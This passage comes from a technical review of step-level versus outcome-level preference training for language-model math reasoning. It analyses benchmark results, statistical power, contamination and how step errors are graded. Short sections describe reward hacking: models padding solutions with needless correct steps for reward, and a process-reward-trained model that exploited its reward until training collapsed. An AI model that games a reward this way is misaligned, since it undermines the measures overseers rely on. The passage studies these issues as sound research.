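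These leads are larger than most of those on shorter solutions, but much of the gap seems to come from a weak DPO baseline. GRPO also used only final answers as labels, and it beat DPO by 2.3 to 12.4 points on MATH500 and by 9.6 to 13.2 on AIME. It also beat Step-DPO on MATH500 for all three models and roughly matched it on AIME. The comparison may understate GRPO's performance, because Xiong and colleagues limited its training solutions to 4,096 tokens and allowed 8,192 for the other two methods. In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, by contrast, DPO with refreshed outcome-level pairs did as well as GRPO.

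Several details could have put DPO at a disadvantage:

- Sampling. With two candidates at each of four positions and eight rollouts per candidate, the step-level arm used 64 partial solutions per problem, compared with four whole solutions in the other arm. (The appendix mentions four candidates, which would double the 64.)
- Hard problems. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, four attempts include both a right and a wrong solution only 34% of the time. The outcome-level arm therefore had few pairs for problems at the level of AIME, where its deficit was largest.
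- Settings. Both arms used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, which is 20 times the rate in Step-DPO's original experiments, and the same $\beta$ of 0.1, although whole solutions were far longer than single steps.
- Number of updates. The appendix describes one pass through the data per round for both arms, with 256 pairs per update. The main text instead describes four passes for Step-DPO, with 32 pairs per update. If the main text is right, Step-DPO made 32 times as many updates for the same number of pairs.

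The step-level labels were also noisy. If two candidate steps each led to the right answer 25% of the time, their measured success rates over eight rollouts each would still differ enough to form a pair almost three times in four. Step-DPO did well anyway, which fits the earlier finding that more rollouts per step bring little benefit.

DeepSeek's distilled models, which were fine-tuned on about ten times as many R1 solutions and had no preference training, scored higher than Xiong and colleagues' Step-DPO models at all three sizes. At 7B, the distilled model scored 92.8% on MATH500 and 55.5% on AIME, compared with 88.5% and 48.5% for the Step-DPO model. Someone with access to a stronger model's solutions may therefore gain more from collecting additional ones than from building step-level pairs.

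Yu and colleagues used this same distilled model in their GPO experiment. Even after training on critical-step pairs, their model scored 6 points below the 92.8% that DeepSeek had reported on MATH500 before any preference training. A tight limit on answer length could explain the gap, in which case the critical-step pairs might have helped partly by making the model finish sooner.

Some researchers now use step-level pairs for a narrower purpose. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) uses them in a first stage of training that teaches a model to correct its own steps. Liu and colleagues also describe several methods for AI agents in the 2026 version of their survey. One looks for critical steps in an agent's failed attempts, samples alternatives, and trains on those that lead to success.

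### Why DeepSeek chose final-answer rewards

In 2025, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO, starting from a pretrained model with no fine-tuning on worked solutions. For mathematics, the reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and the output had the required format. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the model's solutions became much longer without a direct reward for length.

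*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for not using learned reward models, whether they score whole solutions or steps. The first is reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task better. Liu and colleagues describe models that pad their solutions with correct but unnecessary steps to earn more reward. In the pen problem, a model rewarded for every correct step could keep repeating that 4 × 12 = 48. The second reason is that retraining the reward model takes computing power and complicates training.

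DeepSeek had also tried process reward models early in the project. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company gave them up partly because it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

These last two difficulties also apply to step-level pairs, but reward hacking is less of a concern. If rollouts and an answer key supply the labels, there is no learned reward model to exploit. Repeating a correct step also brings no benefit when the pairs are fixed, because the loss only compares the two outputs in each pair. The risk returns when a process reward model selects new pairs in every round.

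Final answers may also have been enough because of the amount of data. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 updates, each on 16 solutions to each of 32 problems, or about 5.3 million solutions in total. The noise in final-answer labels can average out over that many solutions, but much less so over 10,000 pairs. DeepSeek's result shows that step labels are not necessary at this scale, but without a comparison with step-level pairs, we can't tell whether they would have helped.

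### Step-level credit in online reinforcement learning

Researchers have since returned to step-level credit, mostly as an addition to final-answer rewards. Liu and colleagues describe several such methods, of which VPPO is the closest to a step-level pair. It uses a process reward model to find the first wrong step, rewards the steps before it, and penalizes only that step and those after it. In the pen problem, it would reward steps 1 and 2 of the wrong solution and penalize steps 3 to 5. PRPO turns scores for parts of a solution into training signals for individual tokens and aligns them with the signal from the final answer.

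Experiments with a third method, PAPO, show why the final answer still matters. A model trained on process rewards alone exploited the reward, and training collapsed. Multiplying the process reward by the final-answer reward brought only small and inconsistent gains over the final-answer reward alone. PAPO therefore uses the process reward only to compare solutions with the right final answer.

Liu and colleagues conclude that whether reinforcement learning needs process rewards is still an open question. They find better evidence for using step scores to choose among finished solutions. In one experiment, researchers sampled up to 1,860 solutions per MATH problem from GPT-4 and had a reward model choose one. The chosen solutions were right 78.2% of the time with a process reward model and 72.4% with a model that scored whole solutions. Step scores thus contain useful information, but training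 against them for a long time is difficult. A short run on fixed pairs avoids much of this difficulty but misses the benefit of training on newly sampled solutions.

### Which models the evidence covers

Nearly all comparisons between step-level and outcome-level pairs use models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters from the Mistral, Llama, DeepSeekMath and Qwen families, including a few that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The exceptions are InternLM2-20B and Qwen2-72B. The evidence for large models comes mostly from a single comparison on Qwen2-72B, which was released in 2024, with one training run for each kind of pair.

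These models are far behind current ones. In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, the best model trained with Step-DPO solved 48.5% of the AIME 2024 problems. Liu and colleagues list scores of 76.7% for Qwen3-8B, which is about the same size, and about 92% for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those three models date from 2025, and the leading models have improved a great deal since.

With stronger models, an advantage of the size seen so far would be hard to detect on the usual benchmarks. Qwen2-72B made about 4% fewer errors after step-level training than after outcome-level training. For a model that already solves 95% of MATH, a 4% reduction in errors would be a gain of 0.2 points, or 10 of the 5,000 test problems.

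## Testing on problems unlike the training set

Most of the preference pairs described so far come from GSM8K and MATH problems or rewritten versions of them, and most of the test scores come from the same kinds of problems. Lai and colleagues, for example, built their 10,000 pairs from two collections of augmented problems, MetaMath and MMIQC, plus some algebra word problems. A model can improve on such tests by learning habits that suit one style of problem. To find out whether a model learns anything more general from step-level pairs, researchers need test problems from another source.

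Papers call such problems out-of-distribution, but which problems qualify depends on the training set. Mohsin and colleagues trained on harder problems, so even GSM8K counts as out-of-distribution in their work.

### GaoKao2023 and OCWCourses

Papers in this literature often use two outside tests, GaoKao2023 and OCWCourses. GaoKao2023 has 385 problems. Xu and colleagues describe them as translated questions from the 2023 Chinese university entrance exam, while Chen and colleagues say the set also includes questions from two American exams of that year. OCWCourses, which some papers call Minerva Math, has 272 undergraduate problems in science and mathematics, most of which need several steps.

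Both test sets are small. The standard error is 2.5 points for a score of 45% on GaoKao2023 and 2.8 points for a score of 30% on OCWCourses. Even if two models disagree on only 10% of the problems, one must lead by roughly 12 problems on GaoKao2023 or 10 on OCWCourses for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

Repeating the training adds more variation. In *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026), two runs of one reinforcement learning method that differed only in random seed solved 100 and 90 problems on Minerva Math (36.8% and 33.1%). Two runs of a second method differed by 11 problems, and two runs of a longer version of the first differed by only 3. Short DPO runs on fixed pairs may vary less than reinforcement learning, but a 10-problem lead on this set from one run per method is weak evidence that the method is better.

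### Two experiments that disagree

Chen and colleagues tested SVPO, their step-level method with an added value head, on both sets. All four models in the table started from DeepSeekMath-Base-7B.

| Training | GaoKao2023 | OCWCourses |
|---|---|---|
| fine-tuning only | 43.1 | 27.5 |
| outcome-level DPO | 45.4 | 28.3 |
| SVPO without regularization | 46.2 | 32.1 |
| SVPO | 47.1 | 34.2 |

SVPO leads outcome-level DPO by 1.7 points on GaoKao2023, which is only six or seven problems, and by 5.9 points on OCWCourses, which is 16 problems. The OCWCourses lead is 3.1 standard errors if exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of the problems, and 2.2 if that happens on 20%. Without the regularization term, the leads shrink to about 3 problems on GaoKao2023 and 10 on OCWCourses, and neither is clearly beyond chance.

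Xu and colleagues got a different result with Step-DPO. The table shows the change in score with each method, in percentage points, compared with the model before preference training. The number of problems is in brackets.

| Base model | GaoKao2023: DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO | OCWCourses: DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 0.0 (0) | −0.7 (−3) | +4.7 (+18) | −3.0 (−8) | −3.7 (−10) | −0.8 (−2) |
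| Llama-3-8B | −8.8 (−34) | −0.8 (−3) | +1.6 (+6) | −2.6 (−7) | +1.1 (+3) | +2.6 (+7) |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | +0.8 (+3) | +0.8 (+3) | +1.3 (+5) | −0.7 (−2) | −1.1 (−3) | +1.1 (+3) |
| Qwen2-7B | −24.2 (−93) | −0.5 (−2) | +0.5 (+2) | −7.7 (−21) | 0.0 (0) | +2.6 (+7) |

Step-DPO easily beats DPO on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, but DPO had badly damaged both models. On DeepSeekMath, the only model that DPO did not damage, the two methods tie on GaoKao2023 and Step-DPO solves one fewer problem on OCWCourses. On MetaMath-Mistral-7B, Step-DPO trails DPO by 3 and 2 problems on these two tests, even though it led by 4.1 points on MATH and 8.9 on GSM8K.

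Nearly all the Step-DPO changes are too small to interpret individually, so it helps to add them up. On MATH, Step-DPO improved these four models by half a point on average. If that gain had carried over in full, the models would have given about 13 more right answers across the eight outside results than before Step-DPO, but they gave 15 fewer. The shortfall of about 28 answers is 1.7 standard errors at 10% disagreement, which is weak evidence that the gain shrinks on unfamiliar problems.

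Full-Step-DPO gained 46 correct answers in total, or 1.8 points on average, close to its average gain of 1.9 points on MATH. This method, which weights all steps of a whole solution almost evenly, kept its gain on the hard outside sets, while the method that contrasts a single step did not. A fair comparison would still need an outcome-level run that did not collapse on half of the models.

Xu and colleagues also used five easier sets totaling 5,610 elementary word problems. Two of them, GSM-IC2 and GSM-ICM, add irrelevant facts to a problem, as if the shop in the pen problem also stocked three boxes of pencils. Step-DPO changed the five-set average by between −0.1 and +0.3 points. On GSM8K, it had added 1.9 points for MetaMath-Mistral-7B and 1.6 for Llama-3-8B, so most of that gain seems to be specific to GSM8K. Full-Step-DPO's gains also shrank, from an average of 2.4 points on GSM8K to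 0.9 on the five easier sets. On DeepSeekMath, Step-DPO and DPO were again almost level, at 86.7% and 86.5%.

### What could explain the conflict

The SVPO models write and run Python code, unlike the models in Xu and colleagues' experiment. Before preference training, the SVPO version of DeepSeekMath already scored 12.7 points higher on GaoKao2023 and 8.4 higher on OCWCourses, but only 5.2 higher on MATH. The fine-tuning data also differed, but code probably helps most on science problems with awkward arithmetic.

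Code also changes what counts as a step. In SVPO, a step either contains some analysis, a program and the program's output, or states the answer. The whole calculation in the pen problem could fit into one step, and the second step would state "40 dollars". A pair that contrasts steps this large is closer to an outcome-level pair than a Step-DPO pair is, because Step-DPO contrasts single sentences.

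Both arms of the SVPO comparison presumably used code, though, so code alone cannot explain SVPO's lead over DPO. Using code also did not guarantee a large gain. When Chen and colleagues applied SVPO to Llama-3-8B, its OCWCourses score rose from 10.3% to 11.1%, a gain of 2 problems, compared with 18 for DeepSeekMath. Llama-3-8B gained 9 problems on GaoKao2023. They did not report an outcome-level run for Llama-3-8B. DeepSeekMath's large gain on OCWCourses may depend on its extra mathematical training, or it may be partly luck.

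A more serious difference is which model wrote the pairs. SVPO's pairs came from the model's own search. In their overview of training methods, Chen and colleagues describe outcome-level DPO as relying on solutions from GPT-4. If their DPO baseline worked that way, the comparison changed the source of the pairs as well as the kind of pair. In the other experiment, MetaMath-Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B presumably learned from other models' steps. With Step-DPO, these two models lost 13 problems in total on the two hard outside sets, while DeepSeekMath and Qwen2-7B lost 2. This is what we would expect if the source of the pairs mattered, but the difference is well within chance.

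SVPO's extra loss terms could matter more outside the training distribution than inside it. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) cites evidence that the reward implied by a DPO-trained model is up to 7% less accurate than a separately trained reward model at ranking unfamiliar outputs. About half of SVPO's lead on GaoKao2023 and over a third of its lead on OCWCourses come from its regularization, which relies on the value head. Any such advantage would come from the value head, which an outcome-level method could also have.

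Given these explanations, the 16-problem lead on OCWCourses is the only result on the two hard sets that clearly favours step-level training. It comes from a single run of a method with several other changes.

### Competition problems

Lai and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen2-72B on AIME 2024 and on Odyssey-MATH, another set of competition-level problems.

| Model | AIME 2024, before | After Step-DPO | Odyssey-MATH, before | After Step-DPO |
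|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B, fine-tuned | 1 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 44.2% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 5 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 47.0% | 50.1% |

The AIME results provide almost no evidence, since the two models together went from 6 right answers to 7. The Odyssey-MATH gains of 2.8 and 3.1 points are better evidence. The published percentages fit a set of 387 problems, so the gains are 11 and 12 problems. Each gain is just under two standard errors if the results before and after training disagree on 10% of the problems, and both models improved. The same models gained 3.0 and 1.4 points on MATH, so for these large models the improvement does seem to carry over to harder problems.

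But Lai and colleagues ran no outcome-level arm on either test, so whole-solution pairs might have done as well.

Later papers fill this gap only in part. *DiffCoT* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes Step-DPO as a baseline on four models, including the newer Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, but does not include DPO on whole solutions. On SVAMP, one of the easy word-problem sets above, Step-DPO raised three models' scores by 1.3 to 3.5 points and lowered the fourth's by 3.5 points.

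*Step-KTO* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses strong outcome-level baselines, including Pang and colleagues' DPO with the likelihood term. However, its method learns from separate good or bad labels for each step and for the final answer, not from step-level pairs. The step labels come from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which gives the method information that the outcome-level baselines lack. The tests were MATH500, AIME 2024 and 40 problems from a 2023 American competition. With one answer per problem, one more correct answer raises the AIME score by 3.3 points and the score on the 40 problems by 2.5.

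### Science and logic

Xiong and colleagues provide the most direct comparison outside mathematics. GPQA-Diamond has 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. BoardGameQA-Hard has 500 problems in which the model must decide whether a claim follows from rules that can conflict.

| Base model | GPQA-Diamond: DPO | Step-DPO | GRPO | BoardGameQA-Hard: DPO | Step-DPO | GRPO |
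|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.6 | 29.0 | 30.2 | 51.8 | 56.2 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.0 | 48.0 | 46.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0 | 49.2 | 47.0 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 64.5 |

Step-DPO outscores DPO in all six comparisons, by 1.4 to 12.0 points. The largest lead, on GPQA-Diamond, equals about 24 questions, or roughly 3.4 standard errors by the rule of thumb for paired comparisons. The leads of 4.4 and 6.1 points on BoardGameQA-Hard are 2.0 and 2.8 standard errors, and the other three leads are less than two. When Xiong and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B with their planning module, Step-DPO led by 6.8 points on the science questions and 8.0 on the logic problems.

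So step-level pairs can help in other subjects, at least against this weak DPO baseline. GRPO again does about as well as Step-DPO. The experiment does not test transfer from mathematics, because the preference stage alone included about 1,500 science and 2,000 logic problems, drawn from the same benchmarks or modelled on them.

### Whether the models had already seen the test problems

A test on outside problems loses much of its value if the training data included those problems or close copies of them. This is called contamination, and it can occur in the pretraining data, the fine-tuning data or the preference pairs.

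Test problems in the pretraining data raise the scores of both methods, since both start from the same model. This doesn't obviously favour either method, but it leaves fewer problems on which they can differ. A test problem that appears in the preference pairs is worse, because an outcome-level pair would teach the model a complete solution with the right answer, while a one-step pair would teach it one correct step. Such leaks should therefore favour outcome-level training and are unlikely to explain a step-level lead.

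GaoKao2023 offers little protection against pretraining leaks, because DeepSeekMath, Llama 3 and Qwen2 all came out after the 2023 exams. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues describe a check for overlap. Xiong and colleagues exclude MATH500 from fine-tuning, pair construction and rollouts, though they train on the other 4,500 problems of the MATH test set. For AIME, they train on earlier years and test on 2024. They also use GPT-4o to write new problems modelled on AIME and GPQA, and remove any that overlap with the test sets. They do not explain how they detect overlap, and a search for identical text would miss a reworded problem. These precautions also cannot remove any test problems from the base models' pretraining data.

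A newer exam avoids the problem of memorized questions, but it can be too hard to show clear differences between methods. *FIPO* (2026) compares three reinforcement learning methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On AIME 2024 they scored 22%, 36% and 40%. On AIME 2025 the best score was 19%, and the three scores were much closer together. *FIPO* attributes this mainly to harder problems near the limit of what a 7B model can solve. Memorized 2024 problems could produce the same pattern, and the scores alone do not show which explanation is right.

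Changing the numbers in existing problems, such as from four boxes of pens to six, would help detect memorized answers while keeping the difficulty about the same. It would also provide more problems, which these comparisons badly need. If two models disagree on 10% of the problems, a 2-point lead is statistically significant at the usual 95% level only with about 960 problems, or 32 years of AIME exams.

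## Checking the reasoning steps as well as the final answers

Most experiments on preference pairs report only how often the final answer is right. A solution can pass that test with a false step in it, as in this attempt at the pen problem:

1. Four boxes of 12 pens make 48 pens.
2. After Monday, 48 − 18 = 30 pens remain.
3. A third of 30 is 10, so the shop sells 30 − 10 = 20 pens on Tuesday.
4. At 2 dollars each, 20 pens bring in 40 dollars.

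Step 3 is false, because the shop sells 10 pens on Tuesday and has 20 left. Step 4 happens to need 20, so the final answer is still right. An outcome-level pair could use this solution as its chosen response, and training would then make the false step more likely. Someone who builds step-level pairs by reading the steps could reject step 3. If step-level training mainly removes errors of this kind, final-answer accuracy will understate its benefit.

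### An older comparison of step and answer feedback

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) measured both final-answer errors and step errors on GSM8K. For each model, two raters looked for the first major mistake in each of 200 solutions with a correct final answer. A step counted as a major mistake if it contained an incorrect statement, or if the model would have to undo it to reach the right answer. The step-error rate is the share of these solutions with at least one major mistake.

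All the models came from one pretrained model with 70 billion parameters. For process feedback, the researchers fine-tuned it on the worked solutions that come with GSM8K. For outcome feedback, they showed it five worked examples, sampled 96 solutions to each problem, fine-tuned it on those with the right answer, and repeated the cycle. Neither method used preference pairs or DPO, which appeared a year later.

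At test time, each model generated 96 solutions per problem. In the first three rows of the table, the most common answer was taken as the final answer. In the last two, a reward model helped to choose the answer and the solution. The low end of each range is the step-error rate when both raters must report a mistake, and the high end is the rate when one is enough.

| Training | Final-answer error (%) | Step errors among right answers (%) |
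|---|---|---|
| outcome feedback only | 23.5 | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) |
| fine-tuning on worked solutions | 22.3 | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) |
| fine-tuning, then outcome feedback | 20.2 | 12.1 (4.6–19.6) |
| fine-tuning, with a reward model trained on final answers | 14.8 | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) |
| fine-tuning, with a reward model trained on step labels | 14.1 | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) |

The first two models differ by only 16 of 1,319 final answers, but the outcome-trained model makes more step errors. With 200 solutions per model, the gap is 8.4 points, or 2.3 standard errors. It depends heavily on whether both raters must agree that a step is wrong. The gap is 3.1 points (1.3 standard errors) if both must agree and 13.7 points (3.2 standard errors) if one is enough.

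These two models also learned from different sources. One imitated thousands of solutions written by people, while the other saw five examples and then learned from its own text. The third row is closer to the usual setting for preference training, in which the model has already been fine-tuned on worked solutions. There, outcome feedback lowered the final-answer error by 2.1 points and raised step errors by 0.7 points, an increase small enough to be due to chance. So outcome feedback did not clearly damage the reasoning of a model that had already learned to write good steps.

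Results from reward models suggest that step-level and outcome-level feedback may not be sharply divided. Uesato and colleagues trained one reward model only to predict whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer to check it. The result supports the argument that many outcome labels together contain information about steps. They caution that the result may hold mainly in mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

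*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), often cited in favor of step labels, compares reward models by having each pick the best of 500 solutions to a problem. The models trained on step labels picked better solutions than those trained on whole-solution labels, at every amount of training data tested. Because the comparison only covers ranking finished solutions, it doesn't show whether step labels are better for training the model that writes them.

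The experiment also separates two advantages of step labels. One set of whole-solution labels came from checking final answers, and another came from the same large reward model that supplied the step labels. The second set worked noticeably better, although it did not show where any error was. Part of the benefit of step supervision therefore comes from a better-informed labeler.

### How each way of grading steps can mislead

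People can apply a definition of a correct step directly, but they often disagree. Uesato and colleagues discarded about a fifth of their training step labels because the annotators agreed too rarely with others or the problems were ambiguous. Some disagreements concern wording. In one of their examples, a character changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly calculates 6 masks a day, then writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", and reaches the right answer of 12. Uesato and colleagues count this as faulty reasoning, but a more lenient grader might consider it a wording error.

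Using a strong language model to judge reasoning costs less than manual checking. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used Claude to check solutions written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B and reported flawed reasoning in 26% of those with right answers. Lu and colleagues' manual check found a far lower rate, 2 wrong steps in 369, but the two rates can't be compared directly because the studies used different models, problems and graders.

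A model that judges reasoning steps sometimes reports errors that aren't there. In *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025), researchers read 90 solutions that had correct final answers but in which a 7B reasoning model had reported a faulty step. Some of the errors were real, but the model had also flagged correct steps, assumptions and text that contained no reasoning.

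Suppose that a judge flags a share $s$ of the flawed solutions and a share $f$ of the sound ones. If the true share of flawed solutions is $p$, the measured share is

$$\hat p = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

and the measured difference between two models is $(s-f)(p_1-p_2)$. With $s=0.7$ and $f=0.1$, true rates of 20% and 10% appear as 22% and 16%, so a gap of 10 points shrinks to 6. This calculation requires the judge to treat both models alike. If step-level training also makes solutions tidier, and the judge flags tidy text less often, the judge can report an improvement in reasoning that did not occur.

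In ProcessBench, a common test for such judges, the judge must identify the first wrong step in a solution or declare every step correct. The score is the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on solutions without them, so a judge that approves everything scores zero. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low score for a judge trained on pseudo labels and the highest score for one trained with large-scale step supervision.

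Some graders return a score instead of a verdict. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) counts a right-answer solution as flawed if its score falls below a threshold, so the measured rate of flawed solutions depends on the threshold the researchers choose. A process reward model's scores can also be only loosely related to a stronger judge's verdicts. In *Beyond Correctness*, using such a model to discard the lower-scoring half of the right-answer solutions removed 66% of those that Claude considered flawed, compared with the 50% expected from discarding half at random. The share of solutions that were flawed fell from 26% to 18%, but about two thirds of the discarded solutions were sound by Claude's standard.

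Rollouts don't need a judge, but they measure how likely the model is to recover after a step, not whether the step is correct. Suppose that after the false step 3 above, the model recovers by multiplying 20 by 2 in 60% of its continuations. All four rollouts would then fail only 2.6% of the time, so a search for the first wrong step would nearly always miss this one.

Rollouts do catch some faulty steps in solutions that reach the right answer. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, Betty has half the price of a 100-dollar wallet and receives 45 dollars from her family. The model writes that she needs 100 × 2 = 200 dollars in total, but does not use this figure and correctly concludes that she is 5 dollars short. The false step had a low estimated advantage, presumably because many continuations used the wrong figure. Some reward models now have one output for whether a step is correct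 and another for the chance of reaching the right answer, including BiRM and DuaShepherd, which Liu and colleagues describe.

### Step errors after preference training

The Step-KTO experiments give the most relevant figures for mathematics. KTO learns from single solutions marked good or bad, and Step-KTO adds a similar term for each step. Let $r_h$ be the log ratio of step $h$ between the model in training and the reference model, and let $z$ measure how far the model's steps have moved from the reference on average. The value of a step is

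$$v(s_h)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(r_h-z)\big) & \text{if the step is correct}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z-r_h)\big) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are constant weights. Training raises these values along with the corresponding values for whole solutions. It therefore makes correct steps more likely and wrong steps less likely, even within one solution.

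Lin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for three rounds with each method. They then used QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, to look for the earliest error in every MATH500 solution with a correct final answer. The solution counts in the table are calculated from their published percentages.

| Round | Right answers: KTO | Step-KTO | Flawed among them: KTO | Step-KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
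| before training | 267 | 267 | 73 (27.3%) | 73 (27.3%) |
| 1 | 281 | 297 | 69 (24.6%) | 68 (22.9%) |
| 2 | 297 | 318 | 67 (22.6%) | 66 (20.8%) |
| 3 | 303 | 316 | 64 (21.1%) | 63 (19.9%) |

After the third round, Step-KTO had lowered the rate of step errors by 7.4 points, and training on outcome labels alone had lowered it by 6.2. The difference of 1.2 points is 0.4 standard errors. Lin and colleagues describe Step-KTO's reduction as greater and more consistent, but the two models differ by a single flawed solution in every round. Step-KTO's rate is lower mainly because its flawed solutions are divided by a larger number of correct answers.

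The rate can also shift because the models solve different problems. A model that starts to solve harder problems may make more step errors on them without reasoning worse on the rest. Counting only the solutions with a right answer and no flagged step avoids this. Out of 500 problems, Step-KTO produced 253 such solutions and KTO produced 239. That lead of 14 is about the same as Step-KTO's lead of 13 in right answers, and both leads could be due to chance.

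The larger Llama model that labeled Step-KTO's steps also had access to the reference solution. Using a different model as the judge reduces the risk that Step-KTO only trained its model to write steps the labeler would accept, though two language models may miss the same errors.

Lin and colleagues also trained a Step-DPO model from the same starting point, using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to find the errors. After one round it solved 56.8% of MATH500, compared with 58.2% for outcome-level DPO with the likelihood term. That difference of 7 problems could easily be due to chance. This pair of models would have allowed a direct comparison of step errors, but the published step-error rates cover only KTO and Step-KTO.

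*PRO-Step* (2026) found a larger difference in another field, models that search for documents and use them to answer questions. Two of its models had the same search trees and DPO settings and differed only in how their preference pairs were chosen. With pairs chosen by final answers alone, 40.3% of 447 right answers had a flawed intermediate step, compared with 26.8% of 474 when a process reward model guided the choice. The gap of 13.5 points is more than four standard errors.

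This may be because the outcome-trained model had about twice as many flawed solutions to imitate. Of the chosen solutions, 19.8% reached the correct answer through flawed reasoning when selection used only outcomes, compared with 10.7% when it used step scores.

This is good evidence that step scores can improve reasoning more than answer accuracy suggests. It is weaker evidence about mathematics, because a false calculation usually leads to a wrong answer, whereas a model can run a useless search and still find the right one. It also comes from using step scores to choose pairs, which is different from building pairs that diverge at a single step.

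### Success rates from each step

Setlur and colleagues plotted the average success rate, which earlier sections called $Q$, at each step of a mathematical solution. Per-step DPO raised this rate above the fine-tuned model's at every step, while ordinary DPO raised it only at steps that were irrelevant to the solution.

They attribute the difference to credit assignment. The model they fine-tuned on solutions with misleading steps often wrote such steps itself. Per-step DPO should counteract this tendency.

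But a higher success rate doesn't mean that the steps are correct. In the example above, training might teach the model to always multiply the last number by 2 after the false step 3. The success rate from that step could then rise from 60% to 90%, even though the step would still be false.

The plot may also partly repeat the accuracy results. A model that solves more problems will tend to succeed more often from any point in a solution, and ordinary DPO did not improve accuracy in this experiment. Having one fixed model complete the partial solutions of both trained models would isolate the quality of the steps, because any difference in success would then come from the steps already written. People would still need to grade a sample to find the false steps that the fixed model can recover from.

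### Ranking pairs without writing solutions

Another indirect measure is whether a trained model gives a higher implicit reward to the correct member of a pair. The implicit reward is $\beta$ times the log ratio from the DPO loss, so it measures how training has changed the probability of each output, not which output the model is more likely to write. Suppose training lowers the probability of a false step from 60% to 50% and raises that of the correct step from 20% to 30%. The correct step then has the higher implicit reward, but the model still writes the false step more often.

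By this measure, the Step-DPO model of Lai and colleagues did better than their DPO model, and it also had a wider reward margin, the gap between the two rewards. Lai and colleagues conclude that models trained with ordinary DPO cannot pinpoint errors, but the choice of validation pairs probably favored Step-DPO. They report using 5,000 items of "Step-DPO training data" and 3,000 for evaluation, which suggests that the evaluation pairs also contrasted single steps. If so, the test matched the Step-DPO model's training, while the DPO model was trained on whole solutions but had to rank steps that followed a shared prefix.

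The margins are even harder to compare because they grow with output length. A DPO model could have a small margin on steps even if it has learned a lot about whole solutions. Testing both models on both kinds of pair and dividing the margins by length would make the comparison fairer.

The SVPO experiments give a reason to distrust ranking accuracy altogether. The language model ranked its training pairs well but new pairs poorly. Chen and colleagues built the new pairs by running tree search on 200 test problems from GSM8K and 200 from MATH. The separate value head was more stable, even when trained only on preferences. Chen and colleagues conclude that the language model's implicit reward overfits easily.

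Some of the failure may come from the labels. The search gives a partial solution a value of zero unless the next step finishes it, so a candidate visited only a few times gets a rough score. Some of the new pairs may therefore label the better step as rejected, in which case no model could rank every pair as labeled. The training pairs came from the same kind of search, so near-perfect accuracy on them would suggest memorization.

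Despite ranking new pairs poorly, this model solved more problems than the outcome-level DPO model. A model can thus be good at either ranking or solving without being good at the other, and neither set of plots shows whether a model's steps are correct. The SVPO test compares the language model with its value head, so it also doesn't show whether outcome-level training would overfit less.

### The missing comparison

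There is very little evidence on step validity in mathematics. Uesato and colleagues had people grade the steps but did not use preference pairs. Lin and colleagues graded the steps after preference training, but their method uses separate labels, and their outcome-level model had almost the same number of flawed solutions. The other mathematics studies measure success rates or rankings. None of these experiments trains the same base model separately on step-level and outcome-level pairs and then grades the steps in both sets of solutions.

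Such a comparison would need no further training wherever researchers have kept both models. The number of solutions is a greater constraint. If each model solves 55% of MATH500 and about 20% of the solutions with right answers contain a step error, these error rates must differ by at least 6.7 points to pass the usual 95% threshold. On the full set of 5,000 MATH problems, a difference of 2.1 points would be enough.

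A strong model could do most of the grading without knowing which training method produced each solution. People would check a random sample of both approved and flagged solutions, because checking only the flagged ones would find false alarms but not missed errors. The graders should also report results for the problems that both trained models solved, so that a difference in accuracy is not mistaken for a difference in reasoning.
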